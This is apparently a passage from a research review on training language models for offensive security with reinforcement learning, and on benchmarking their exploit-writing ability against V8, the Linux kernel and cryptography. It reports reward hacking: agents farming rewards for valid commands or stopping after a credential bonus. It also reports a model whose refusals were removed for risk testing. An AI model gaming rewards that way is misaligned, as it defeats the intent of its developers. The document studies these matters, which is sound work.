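Two papers from 2025 had already applied RLVR to interactive security tasks when Normann and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had done so. The first, *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács, 2025), introduces a collection of puzzles called Random-Crypto. Each puzzle hides a flag behind a flawed use of encryption. A program can generate almost unlimited variations on 50 types of puzzle, each with a definite answer, by changing the keys and other details. These puzzles are more like mathematics problems than any other security task in this section.

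The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and let it run Python code. They used only easy puzzles because, in early trials with harder ones, the model found the flag so rarely that it learned to earn the smaller rewards for correctly formatted output instead.

After training, the model solved 88–90% of easy test puzzles at least once in eight tries. The paper gives the model's score before training as 10% in one place and 35% in another, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, though large either way. The trained model was still unreliable, solving only 14–24% of the puzzles in more than half of its eight tries. Some of the improvement came from learning basic tool use, such as running its code and waiting for the result instead of inventing an answer.

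Muzsai and colleagues tested whether the gains carried over to other types of task by trying the model on 120 challenges from picoCTF, a student hacking contest that also covers websites, forensics and reverse engineering. They had trained one version with hints, one without, and one with hints that were removed partway through. The two versions that received hints solved 18% of the challenges, up from between 7% and 10%. The version trained without hints reached 8%, a gain of one point, although it had been the most consistent of the three on the kind of puzzle used in training. The scores could not have been much higher, because 95 of the 120 challenges came with files that the agent could not handle efficiently.

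On a multiple-choice cryptography exam, one version's score rose by 15 points to 19%, and the other two barely changed. The researchers interpret the gain as transferable problem-solving, but the scores are too low to support that. Each question had four to eight options, and the model got eight tries. If one option was correct, random guessing would have produced a right answer at least once on 66–90% of the questions. A model scoring 19% must mostly have failed to give usable answers, so the gain may reflect better handling of an unfamiliar format rather than better cryptography.

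### Pentest-R1's two stages

In *Pentest-R1*, Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model in two stages for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. In the first stage, the model earned a reward for proposing commands close to those in more than 500 expert walkthroughs of practice machines, but it didn't run them. In the second, it practised on live capture-the-flag tasks and learned from the results of its own commands.

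The researchers also trained versions with only one of the stages, and one that imitated the walkthroughs by ordinary supervised fine-tuning. They counted a task as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of three tries:

| Training | AutoPenBench tasks solved, of 33 | Cybench tasks solved, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 |
| Imitation of walkthroughs | 1 | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning on walkthroughs | 3 | 5 |
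| Reinforcement learning on live tasks | 3 | 4 |
| Both reinforcement learning stages | 8 | 6 |

Combining training on walkthroughs with live practice worked better than either alone, most clearly on AutoPenBench, a set of penetration-testing tasks. The walkthroughs may have taught the model enough to succeed occasionally, which gave live practice some successes to reinforce. However, the combined training's advantage was only five tasks on AutoPenBench and one or two on Cybench.

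After training, the model finished eight AutoPenBench tasks, up from one, but the share of intermediate steps it completed rose only from 29.7% to 33.4%. It may have become better at completing attacks it would previously have abandoned. It may also have found routes outside the benchmark's list of steps, which Kong and colleagues say is possible.

Imitation added nothing for Pentest-R1, but it accounted for most of PrivEsc-LLM's improvement, probably because the two models imitated different kinds of examples. PrivEsc-LLM learned from runs on machines much like those in the test, recorded with the same tools it later used. Pentest-R1 learned from walkthroughs by people working on other machines, and a second language model had to make up the reasoning that might have led to each command.

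Normann and colleagues also found that a student model learned less from demonstrations when the larger model producing them knew the solution in advance. Those runs were shorter and succeeded more often, but a student that imitated them succeeded in 65.2% of validation runs, compared with 73.2% for one that imitated runs by a model exploring without help. The dead ends and recoveries in the unaided runs apparently helped the student learn.

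### How rewards for intermediate steps can trap an agent

Partial credit can also backfire, as a student project at Stanford University shows. The students built a simulated company network with four vulnerable machines, then trained a 9-billion-parameter attacker against a defender trying to secure the machines. They gave the attacker small rewards for issuing valid commands and for reaching certain stages of an attack.

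The attacker first learned to scan the network repeatedly, collecting the reward for valid commands without attacking anything. After the students reduced that reward and penalized repeated scans, it learned to steal login credentials, which earned a one-time bonus, and then stopped. It took full control of a machine only after the students removed the bonus, so that stolen credentials were useful only for getting further.

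If almost no attempt takes over a machine, the highest scores go to attempts that collect the bonus and then avoid the penalties for failed commands. The agent therefore learns to stop, even though the developer meant the bonus to encourage it to continue.

After training with the final rewards, the attacker stole credentials in 71% of episodes, compared with 5% for an untrained model. It captured a flag from an ordinary user's account in 21%, compared with 2%, and once captured a flag that required root access. Despite these successes, its average reward was lower than the untrained model's, because it kept trying difficult attacks that usually failed. These figures come from a single training run and were measured on the network the attacker trained on, so they don't show whether it could attack other networks.

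The PrivEsc-LLM experiments ran into a milder version of the problem when they added a bonus for gaining root in fewer rounds. Only successful runs could earn the bonus, but the agent still began trying familiar attacks before checking whether the machine had the corresponding weakness. By the end of training, its success rate on validation machines was 75%, compared with 83% for an agent rewarded only for success. All the reward schemes tested eventually produced overfitting, in which the model kept succeeding on its training machines while getting worse on new ones.

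Partial credit can still be useful. The Stanford students also tried giving almost no positive rewards, and the model's commands soon became nonsense. On the robot puzzles, partial credit helped get learning started.

Another way to deal with rare success is to show the model the answer. *Minerva* (Alam, Piplai and colleagues, 2026) does this for threat intelligence, the defensive work of sorting vulnerability reports and descriptions of attacks into standard categories. When every attempt at a question fell short, the system revealed the correct label, had the model write a justification for it, and later trained the model on the best justifications without the label. Across four models and 12 benchmarks, scores were 15.8 percentage points higher than those of the untrained models and 4.3 points higher than with ordinary GRPO. The method works well for classification because the correct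 labels are already recorded, but applying it to exploit development would require a working attack, which often doesn't exist yet.

### Studies that used imitation instead

Several well-known projects trained models for offensive security without reinforcement learning. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned 658 old capture-the-flag challenges into environments that an agent can attack. An expert can take an hour to set up one challenge by hand, but their system set up each one in about half a second, and 98% passed repeated checks.

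The researchers used these environments to collect training examples, though they would also suit RLVR. Two existing models attempted the challenges, and an attempt counted as successful if it captured the flag. Smaller models were then trained to imitate 486 of the successful runs. The flag check was used to select this training data, but the smaller models were never rewarded for their own attempts. Their scores on three benchmarks rose by up to 9.9 percentage points, and the largest, with 32 billion parameters, solved 31.9% of tasks on the first try.

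*Cyber-Zero* (2025), the predecessor of *CTF-Dojo*, describes training without working environments, on simulated runs in which language models generated both the agent's commands and the computer's replies. Scores rose by up to 11.4 points, at least as large a gain as from real environments. At this level, then, a model can learn a good deal from plausible examples of how security work proceeds, even when nobody has run the commands. But a simulated computer can't confirm that a new attack works, so this approach is unlikely to take a model far beyond the knowledge already in the models that generated its training data.

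Chen and colleagues' work comes closest to exploit development in the strict sense. They also relied on imitation, fine-tuning models to write exploits for publicly known vulnerabilities, and left RLVR for future work. They anticipate that a simple check on whether the exploit ran can't distinguish an almost-correct attempt from a useless one.

### Larger models and commercial training environments

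AI companies have applied similar training to much larger models but have published less about the results. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. Anyone who downloaded the model could retrain it, so the researchers wanted to know how dangerous a skilled and well-funded attacker could make it. They removed its tendency to refuse harmful requests, then used reinforcement learning on capture-the-flag tasks to make it as good at hacking as they could. The final test used the hardest challenges, which they had kept out of training, and five simulated networks.

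The retrained model still fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its threshold for high cybersecurity risk. This result helped persuade OpenAI to release gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues also briefly tried supervised fine-tuning and better scaffolds for the cybersecurity tasks, and found them "minimally effective". One reason may be that gpt-oss had already been trained extensively with reinforcement learning on other tasks, so it had less to gain from additional examples than a small model would. The experiment estimated the most that one model could do with the methods of mid-2025, and newer models and methods have since surpassed both.

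By October 2026, at least one large model's general training included security tasks. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a paper from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a model with 1.02 trillion parameters that was trained on programming, office work, visual tasks and cybersecurity in a single reinforcement learning run costing $2.6 million. The security tasks included reproducing known vulnerabilities in real software. The model's scores on Xiaomi's own cybersecurity benchmark rose during the run, as did its scores in the other areas. Because the model was trained on everything together, it is unclear how much of the security gain came from security tasks and how much from programming.

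AI companies can also buy training environments. Bugcrowd (2026) announced in May that it was selling hundreds of thousands of them, built from real vulnerabilities in open-source software, and that leading language model developers were already using them. The environments cover finding, exploiting and fixing flaws. Brumley, who leads this work, bases their design on how he trains students to hack.

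The tasks get harder in two separate ways. The targets range from toy programs through contest challenges and ordinary open-source software to heavily defended programs such as browsers, and the goals range from triggering a flaw to using it to run the model's own code. A model can therefore practise a new skill on an easy target before trying it on a harder one. The company uses benchmarks to find where the strongest models get stuck, then builds environments that train the skills they lack.

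Brumley uses newly discovered flaws because a model can't have memorized a solution that nobody has published. He also warns against telling the model which function contains the flaw. Doing so makes the task easier to grade, but it removes the need to search a large program. That search is much of what makes real vulnerability research hard.

Neither Bugcrowd's announcement nor Brumley's talk reports how much a model improved after training in these environments, and Brumley says his team can't take credit for how far the models have come. They do establish that some leading developers train models specifically for security work. A general-purpose model's skill at writing exploits may therefore come partly from such training, rather than entirely from training on mathematics and ordinary programming.

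### Small models and known weaknesses

Most experiments with published before-and-after results used models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, so it's hard to predict how the same training would affect a leading model. A stronger model gets more training signal from difficult tasks, but it has less to learn from tasks like these, and Claude Opus 4.7 had no room to improve on the privilege-escalation test. Researchers would need much harder tasks to measure any benefit.

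The weaknesses were also of known types. The privilege-escalation scenarios cover mistakes that standard courses teach, and capture-the-flag authors design their challenges to be solvable. Every machine in the PrivEsc-LLM test had an exploitable weakness, so the agent could assume there was something to find. Normann and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure false reports, or whether the agent would give up on a machine with no weakness. Someone searching for zero-days spends much of their time on code that turns out to be sound, and has to decide when to move on.

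None of these experiments tested whether training helps a model find an unknown flaw in hardened software, such as a browser or an operating system kernel, and build a working exploit for it. Bugcrowd's environments come closest, since they use flaws that were new when the company found them, but the company has not made its results public. All the experiments trained models on security tasks, so they also leave largely untested the claim that training on mathematics and ordinary code improves a model's ability to write exploits. Testing that claim would require training a model on mathematics and ordinary code alone, then measuring how well it writes exploits.

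## Comparisons of general-purpose models

The strongest published evidence that a model can learn exploitation without security training comes from comparing finished models. In April 2026 Anthropic published *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates a general-purpose model. Carlini and colleagues write, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute its skill at writing exploits to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and say the same improvements made it better at fixing vulnerabilities.

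### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic made two comparisons between Mythos Preview and an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The first tested whether the models could exploit flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, which Mozilla fixed in the next version. Opus 4.6 produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times. In 29 more attempts, it gained control of a register, a small slot that holds a value the processor is working on, which is a step short of a full exploit.

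Both models started from known flaws, so this comparison measures only exploitation. The 181 successes are successful attempts and could involve far fewer flaws. The target was also easier than a real browser, because it imitated the part of Firefox that runs a web page's code but lacked the sandbox that normally confines that part.

The jump from 2 to 181 could come from a much smaller underlying improvement. If an exploit takes six equally hard steps and both models made the same number of attempts, Mythos Preview would have to be about 2.1 times as likely as Opus 4.6 to get through each step, because 2.1 to the sixth power is about 90, roughly the ratio of 181 to 2.

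The second comparison also required the models to find the flaws. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, with roughly 7,000 entry points, or places where a program accepts outside input. Each model gets one run per entry point, and the researchers grade the worst crash it causes on a five-step severity scale, from a basic crash to a complete control-flow hijack, in which the attacker decides which instructions the program runs next.

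| Severity of the worst crash | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | About 250–275 | 595 |
| 3 | 1 | A handful at levels 3 and 4 together |
| 4 | 0 | (included above) |
| 5 (control-flow hijack) | 0 | 10 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, did about as well as Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview caused a little more than twice as many low-grade crashes as either of them, but it was the only one to reach the top of the scale, which it did on ten fully patched programs. Those ten were only about one in 700 of the entry points tested, although the model had just one run at each.

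Both comparisons suggest that Opus 4.6 could already find and trigger flaws but usually couldn't go on to exploit them. Carlini and colleagues had described it a month earlier as much better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Brumley's tests of Gemini and Kimi models on V8 showed the same gap.

### What else changed between the models

These results show that a general-purpose model became much better at exploitation, but not that reinforcement learning on code and mathematics was the cause. Mythos Preview is a new model, not Opus 4.6 with extra RLVR. Anthropic hasn't published enough about either model to separate the effects of size, pretraining data and practice at long tasks with tools, all of which probably changed.

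Any of these could matter for exploitation. A larger model usually retains more information about operating systems and past attacks, and Carlini and colleagues attribute part of language models' success to their "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs." In a few tests on known Linux flaws, Mythos Preview referred to exploitation guides that other people had published. Training as an agent could also have made the model more persistent and better at using a debugger, without improving its understanding of code.

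Anthropic's statement is also imprecise. Carlini and colleagues don't say which training produced the model's abilities in code, reasoning and autonomy. The word "explicitly" could be compatible with training on programming problems that included some security tasks, such as finding a memory error or solving a capture-the-flag challenge. Bugcrowd says that leading developers already use its security environments, which makes this a real possibility for any large model, but there is no public evidence that Anthropic used such tasks for Mythos Preview.

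Anthropic's statement is still some evidence, because the company knows what it trained the model on and had no obvious reason to understate its control over a dangerous ability. At a minimum, it suggests that a developer can create a model that is very good at writing exploits without making that a goal. Comparing two finished models can't show how much of the ability came from RLVR.

### The experiment that would separate the causes

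A proper test would compare copies of one base model. One copy would get no reinforcement learning, and the others would get it on mathematics, ordinary code, or both. The researchers would remove security problems from the training data and have every copy try to exploit the same vulnerabilities using the same scaffold. Another copy, trained by imitation on similar problems, would show whether any improvement comes from reinforcement learning in particular or from additional practice of any kind. A further copy could practise long tasks with tools, since autonomy is one of the three improvements that Anthropic mentions.

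A limited search of the research literature found no published experiment that tests how reinforcement learning on code and mathematics affects a general-purpose model's performance on offensive cyber tasks. The closest is *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), which describes training one copy of a 14-billion-parameter base model with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems, a second on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems, and another by imitation. The researchers tested these models on mathematics, coding, knowledge, planning and general abilities, but not on security.

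A small model would probably fail every exploit task both before and after training, so adding an exploit benchmark to this study would not be enough. GLM-5.1, which is far larger than 14 billion parameters, exploited only 4 of the 898 flaws when Wang and colleagues tested it in ExploitGym. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) also reports that when training on mathematics helped with code, or the reverse, the gains were mostly on problems that the model could already solve fairly often. There are almost no exploit tasks that a small model can solve that often. Researchers could address this by scoring the intermediate steps, as Anthropic's severity scale and ExploitBench do.

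Such comparisons would also have to distinguish a loss of ability from a change in how the model formats its output. *Can One Domain Help Others?* reports that code training lowered a base model's scores in other fields, partly because the model had picked up the rigid format of its training examples and the grading program could no longer find its answers. An exploit benchmark could penalize a model in the same way if, say, the model stopped issuing commands in the form its scaffold expects.

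The large AI companies could do the experiment most easily because they already save copies of their models at successive stages of training. They could compare a copy from just before reinforcement learning with one from just after the mathematics and coding stage. Testing would also be cheap for them. Wang and colleagues estimate that running OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per ExploitGym task, or about $31,000 for the full set.

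### GPT-5.5 and its cybersecurity version

OpenAI has published a comparison that comes closer to holding the model constant. In June 2026 it released the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant of GPT-5.5 for approved security workers. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) gives both models' scores on three benchmarks. The last column below, calculated from those scores, shows the share of GPT-5.5's failures that the specialized model eliminated.

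| Benchmark | What the agent must do | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce a known flaw | 81.8% | 85.6% | 21% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Find a flaw and prove it with an input | 63.1% | 69.8% | 18% |
| ExploitGym | Turn a known flaw into a working exploit | 25.95% | 39.5% | 18% |

The specialized model's failure rate was lower than GPT-5.5's by about the same proportion on all three benchmarks. The score rose most on exploit writing, by more than 13 percentage points, but GPT-5.5 had far more room to improve there.

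It isn't clear how much of the gain came from new skill. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5-Cyber as both more permissive and more capable. Refused tasks count as failures, so a more permissive model can score higher without being more skilled. OpenAI designed an earlier preview of the model mainly to reduce unnecessary refusals. It says the June update went further, but doesn't describe the training or say how many of GPT-5.5's failures were refusals.

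OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.5 is also almost twice the one in the benchmark's paper. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 exploited 120 of 898 flaws, or 13.4%. They ran it in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding tool, with a two-hour limit and the flaws' patches hidden. OpenAI gives neither a time limit nor any other details of its test, so the cause of the difference is unknown.

A longer time limit is one possible explanation, but GPT-5.5's runs in the paper averaged only 70 minutes, so many ended well before the limit. OpenAI may also have used a better scaffold, given the model more information, counted successes differently or tested only part of the benchmark. A score of 25.95% could mean either 233 of the 898 flaws or 48 of the 185 browser flaws. Until OpenAI publishes the details, its two scores are best compared only with each other.

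Upgrading the general model seems to have helped at least as much as specializing it. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 exploited 54 flaws and its successor, GPT-5.5, exploited 120, more than twice as many. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored about one and a half times as high as GPT-5.5. This fits the ability claim, though GPT-5.5, like Mythos Preview, may also have had some security training.

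Results from smaller specialized models are also inconclusive, even when their developers disclose more. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter security model whose score on classifying software weaknesses rose by 6 points to 70.4% after reinforcement learning. The training combined cybersecurity, mathematics and instruction-following, so the gain can't be attributed to any one of them, and classifying a weakness is a very different task from exploiting it.

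### Do coding, mathematics and cyber scores rise together?

If hacking skill is a by-product of general ability, models that improve at coding and mathematics should also improve at security tasks, whichever company made them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on 95 capture-the-flag challenges since 2023. According to an Ars Technica report quoted on Slashdot, AISI found that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview, which AISI had evaluated a month earlier.

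The blog post *Nobody Trained GPT-5.5 to Hack. It Beat Human Cyber Experts Anyway* attributes to AISI the view that cyber skill is emerging as a by-product of better reasoning. The post goes further and asserts that nobody trained the model to hack, which AISI's scores can't establish because they measure only what the finished model can do. Two companies reached a similar level within weeks of each other, which suggests a common cause. That cause could be general progress, or both companies adding security tasks to their training at about the same time.

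Four models appear both in AISI's hardest tests and in Wang and colleagues' ExploitGym results:

| Model | Average pass rate on AISI's expert tasks | Flaws exploited in ExploitGym, of 898 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 120 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 157 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | 7 |

The same two models lead on both tests. AISI's margins of error are 8 to 10 points, so its order within each pair means little. Claude Opus 4.7 nearly matched GPT-5.4 on AISI's tasks but, surprisingly, exploited only about one-eighth as many flaws in ExploitGym. It also exploited fewer there than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, which exploited 15.

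Effort may explain part of this. Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes on each ExploitGym task, compared with 67 minutes for Opus 4.6 and 104 for GPT-5.4. The figures don't show whether Opus 4.7 gave up, declined to continue or mistakenly concluded that it had finished. A low score on an exploit benchmark can reflect how a model approaches the task as well as its ability, which makes these scores hard to compare with coding or mathematics scores.

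A model can also be much better at coding than at developing exploits. Cotra estimated that Opus 4.6 could already complete many software tasks that take an engineer hours, yet Carlini and colleagues put its success rate at developing exploits without help near zero. A model may improve steadily at the separate steps of an exploit with almost no change in its final score until that score rises suddenly. Someone who looked only at coding scores in March would have had little warning of what Mythos Preview could do in April.

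Even a close correlation would be only modest evidence for transfer. Newer models tend to be larger and to have more data and more training of every kind, so their scores on almost any two difficult tests will usually rise together. A more informative comparison would use models of similar size and age that differ widely in coding ability, and check whether those better at coding were also better at writing exploits.

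### From mathematics to cryptography

Mathematics is most directly connected to security through cryptography, which protects data by making an attacker solve a problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Mythos Preview had already found programming mistakes in several cryptographic libraries. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported flaws in the mathematics of the algorithms themselves.

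In about 60 hours of work, Mythos Preview found an unnoticed symmetry in the mathematical structure of HAWK, a method for signing digital messages that is meant to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards institute, and had survived two years of expert review. For the smallest version of HAWK, the discovery reduced the estimated number of operations needed to recover a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, and nobody had deployed HAWK.

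The other result concerned AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. AES-128 encrypts data in ten rounds, and researchers often study versions with fewer rounds to judge the full cipher's safety margin. Mythos Preview sped up the best known attack on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack still requires about 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker, which is too many to be feasible, and it doesn't work on the full cipher.

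Humans contributed more encouragement and project management than mathematics. The researcher who worked on HAWK wasn't an expert in the relevant field and mostly gave the model advice on things like keeping track of its ideas. In the AES project, the model's first responses flatly denied that there was anything to find, and researchers had to tell it repeatedly to look for something new. Each result cost about $100,000 at Anthropic's public prices. A company could hardly afford to use such expensive attempts for routine training.

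*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that anyone can check the HAWK attack by running it on a weakened version of HAWK and seeing whether it recovers the key. The AES improvement can't be checked this way, and two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in it. A proof in Lean could help, but an expert would still have to confirm that it proved the right statement. Complete attacks on weakened ciphers would therefore make good RLVR tasks, while theoretical improvements would be much harder to reward automatically.

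On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and are not simple programming errors. They also say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's new standards for resisting quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

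Government agencies had described the discoveries a few days earlier. On 2 December, the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, and two other agencies said that the discoveries affected some cryptography in current use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The centre's chief technology officer wouldn't identify the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer.

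Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that nobody has said publicly whether the two companies' findings break any algorithm or only weaken the assumptions behind it. According to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the research had not broken RSA-2048, an encryption standard used in online finance. The findings are separate from papers Anthropic published the same week about possible weaknesses in two of the new quantum-resistant algorithms.

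The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so the public lacks the details that Anthropic gave in July, such as how much the researchers helped and what the work cost. Neither company has said whether it trained these models on cryptography.

The NSA and its partner agencies nevertheless connect the cryptographic discoveries with the latest models' success on unsolved mathematical problems. The connection is plausible because finding a weakness in a cryptographic algorithm is largely a mathematical task, so it requires relatively little transfer. Exploiting a memory error in a browser also takes specific knowledge that mathematics doesn't teach. The discoveries therefore support the ability claim for cryptography but add little evidence about exploit writing.

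## Benchmark tests of exploit writing

A benchmark that counts crashes can overstate a model's ability to attack software, because the model may rarely be able to exploit the flaws it triggers. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on CyberGym, which requires only triggering a known flaw. ExploitGym has 520 flaws in ordinary programs, most of them from CyberGym, and GPT-5.5 exploited 71 of the 520 (14%).

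CyberGym is the larger benchmark, with 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 projects. It was most informative when models still struggled to trigger flaws. By April 2026, leading models scored near the maximum on many of the benchmarks used to compare GPT-5.5 with Claude Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI, this made it hard to see that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. Two harder benchmarks released that spring, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, showed the difference.

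### Five tiers between reaching a flaw and running code

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) groups its 16 capabilities into five tiers. Google has fixed all 41 V8 flaws, and the agent receives the fix along with V8's source code. V8 keeps its normal defences, including the heap sandbox, which confines the memory that holds a web page's objects so that corrupting it doesn't immediately give an attacker access to the rest of the program.

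| Tier | What the agent must do | How the grader checks it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Reach the faulty code | Records which lines V8 runs |
| 4 | Trigger the flaw | Runs the same input on the vulnerable and fixed versions |
| 3 | Control memory inside the heap sandbox | Sets random values for the agent's code to find, read or change |
| 2 | Control memory outside the sandbox | Does the same across the whole program |
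| 1 | Take over the program | Checks that V8 jumps to a random address, or runs code of the agent's own |

The grader repeats each test three times, with a different memory layout each time, and gives credit only if the agent's code works every time. Code that relies on an address copied from an earlier run therefore fails. The grader doesn't use a language model, so an agent can't earn credit by claiming it succeeded.

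Lee and Brumley gave each model three runs per flaw, with up to 300 turns in each. A turn is one round of thinking and one use of a tool. Every model reached the faulty code for at least 38 of the 41 flaws, which mostly means that it could read the fix. The models differed much more on the higher tiers. The table shows the number of flaws for which at least one run reached each tier:

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Controlled memory inside the sandbox | Controlled memory outside it | Ran its own code |
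|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any single column is misleading on its own. GPT-5.5 scores almost three-quarters as high as Mythos Preview on triggering flaws, but no higher on running code than MiniMax M2.7, which never controlled any memory. The middle columns show that GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could all turn a crash into some control over memory, but the heap sandbox then stopped them almost every time.

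Mythos Preview, the model that could get past the sandbox, was also slow to do it. In its successful runs, it could read and write memory inside the sandbox by about turn 60, but it didn't run its own code until between turns 110 and 200. The other models probably didn't fail for lack of turns, because they got stuck with widely varying numbers of turns left.

The weaker models' success depended heavily on the type of flaw. They did best with certain errors in how V8 handles WebAssembly, a format for running compiled programs in a browser. In these errors, V8 mistakes one type of data for another, and the relevant code is fairly compact. These models did worst with flaws in the compiler that turns JavaScript into machine code while a page is running. Understanding those flaws requires following the code through several stages of optimization, and the compiler's mistakes often don't cause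 a crash. Mythos Preview exploited both kinds of flaw.

### Why published ExploitBench scores differ

Different reports give Mythos Preview 16, 18 or 21 successes out of 41, and all three numbers are correct because they count different tests. Mythos Preview succeeded on 18 flaws in the main test in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). It succeeded on 16 in a second test, in which the program running the agent sent it automatic "nudges", such as a reminder to submit its work or a request to continue after it had stopped early. The paper combined the two tests and counted 21 different flaws. Only 13 flaws therefore appear in both sets, so a fair amount depends on chance even for the strongest model.

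GPT-5.5's score is zero, one or two, depending on the scaffold and the source. It never ran its own code under the uniform scaffold that Lee and Brumley used for every model, but it succeeded on one flaw with OpenAI's Codex CLI. The public leaderboard later credited a model other than Mythos Preview with two successes, but only with a proprietary scaffold, as Cheng and colleagues note. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark* gives figures from a later conference talk, 21 for Mythos Preview and two for GPT-5.5. The article wrongly describes the automated nudges as human hints.

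Bugcrowd's claim that GPT-5.5 bypassed the V8 sandbox about half of the time doesn't match the paper, in which GPT-5.5 controlled memory outside the sandbox for no more than two flaws in any test. When nudged, GPT-5.5 controlled memory inside the sandbox for 22 of the 41 flaws (54%), so Bugcrowd may have mixed up the tiers. It may instead have used later results.

Nudges didn't help every model. With them, GPT-5.5 controlled memory inside the sandbox for 22 flaws, up from 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's count fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended early with technical failures. Tuning a scaffold for one model may therefore make another look less capable than it is.

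### ExploitGym and the effect of standard defences

ExploitGym covers a wider range of software. Of its 898 vulnerabilities, 520 are in ordinary programs from 161 open-source projects, 185 are in V8 and 193 are in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent gets the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but normally not the fix. It has two hours and one attempt for each task.

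A captured flag counts only if an AI judge confirms that the agent used the intended flaw. Wang and colleagues ran every task with the standard defences off, then switched them on and reran each model on the tasks it had solved.

| Target | Tasks | Mythos Preview, defences off | Mythos Preview, defences on | GPT-5.5, defences off | GPT-5.5, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 520 | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
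| V8 | 185 | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
| Total | 898 | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

The defences stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits and 82% of GPT-5.5's. Among the weaker models, GPT-5.4 went from 54 successes to 3, and the other four went from a combined 38 to zero. With defences on, Mythos Preview exploited about 5% of the full set and GPT-5.5 about 2%. A small part of the drop may not be due to the defences, because a model that succeeds once won't necessarily succeed on a second try.

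Wang and colleagues followed one case step by step in which the defences had an especially clear effect. GPT-5.4 started with a V8 input that caused a crash only in a version built for testing and produced a harmless error message in the normal version. It worked out the underlying cause, found a variation that read the wrong memory, and built on that until it could run code of its choosing. With the defences on, it could no longer run code.

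The models differed most on the Linux kernel. Only Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exploited more than one kernel flaw, and GPT-5.5 did better there than Mythos Preview despite having a lower total. Kernel exploits are difficult because other processes constantly change the layout of memory, and many of the flaws depend on the exact timing of events. A crash also gives the attacker little information about what went wrong.

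With V8's defences on, Mythos Preview exploited 17 of 185 V8 flaws (9%) in ExploitGym and 18 of 41 (44%) in ExploitBench. ExploitBench provides the fix, which points directly to the cause, and counts the best of three runs. The flaws also differ. Many of ExploitGym's V8 flaws came from automated fuzzing, and Wang and colleagues found these less exploitable than the ones people had reported. Neither percentage is a general success rate for attacks on Chrome.

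### Flags captured through the wrong flaw

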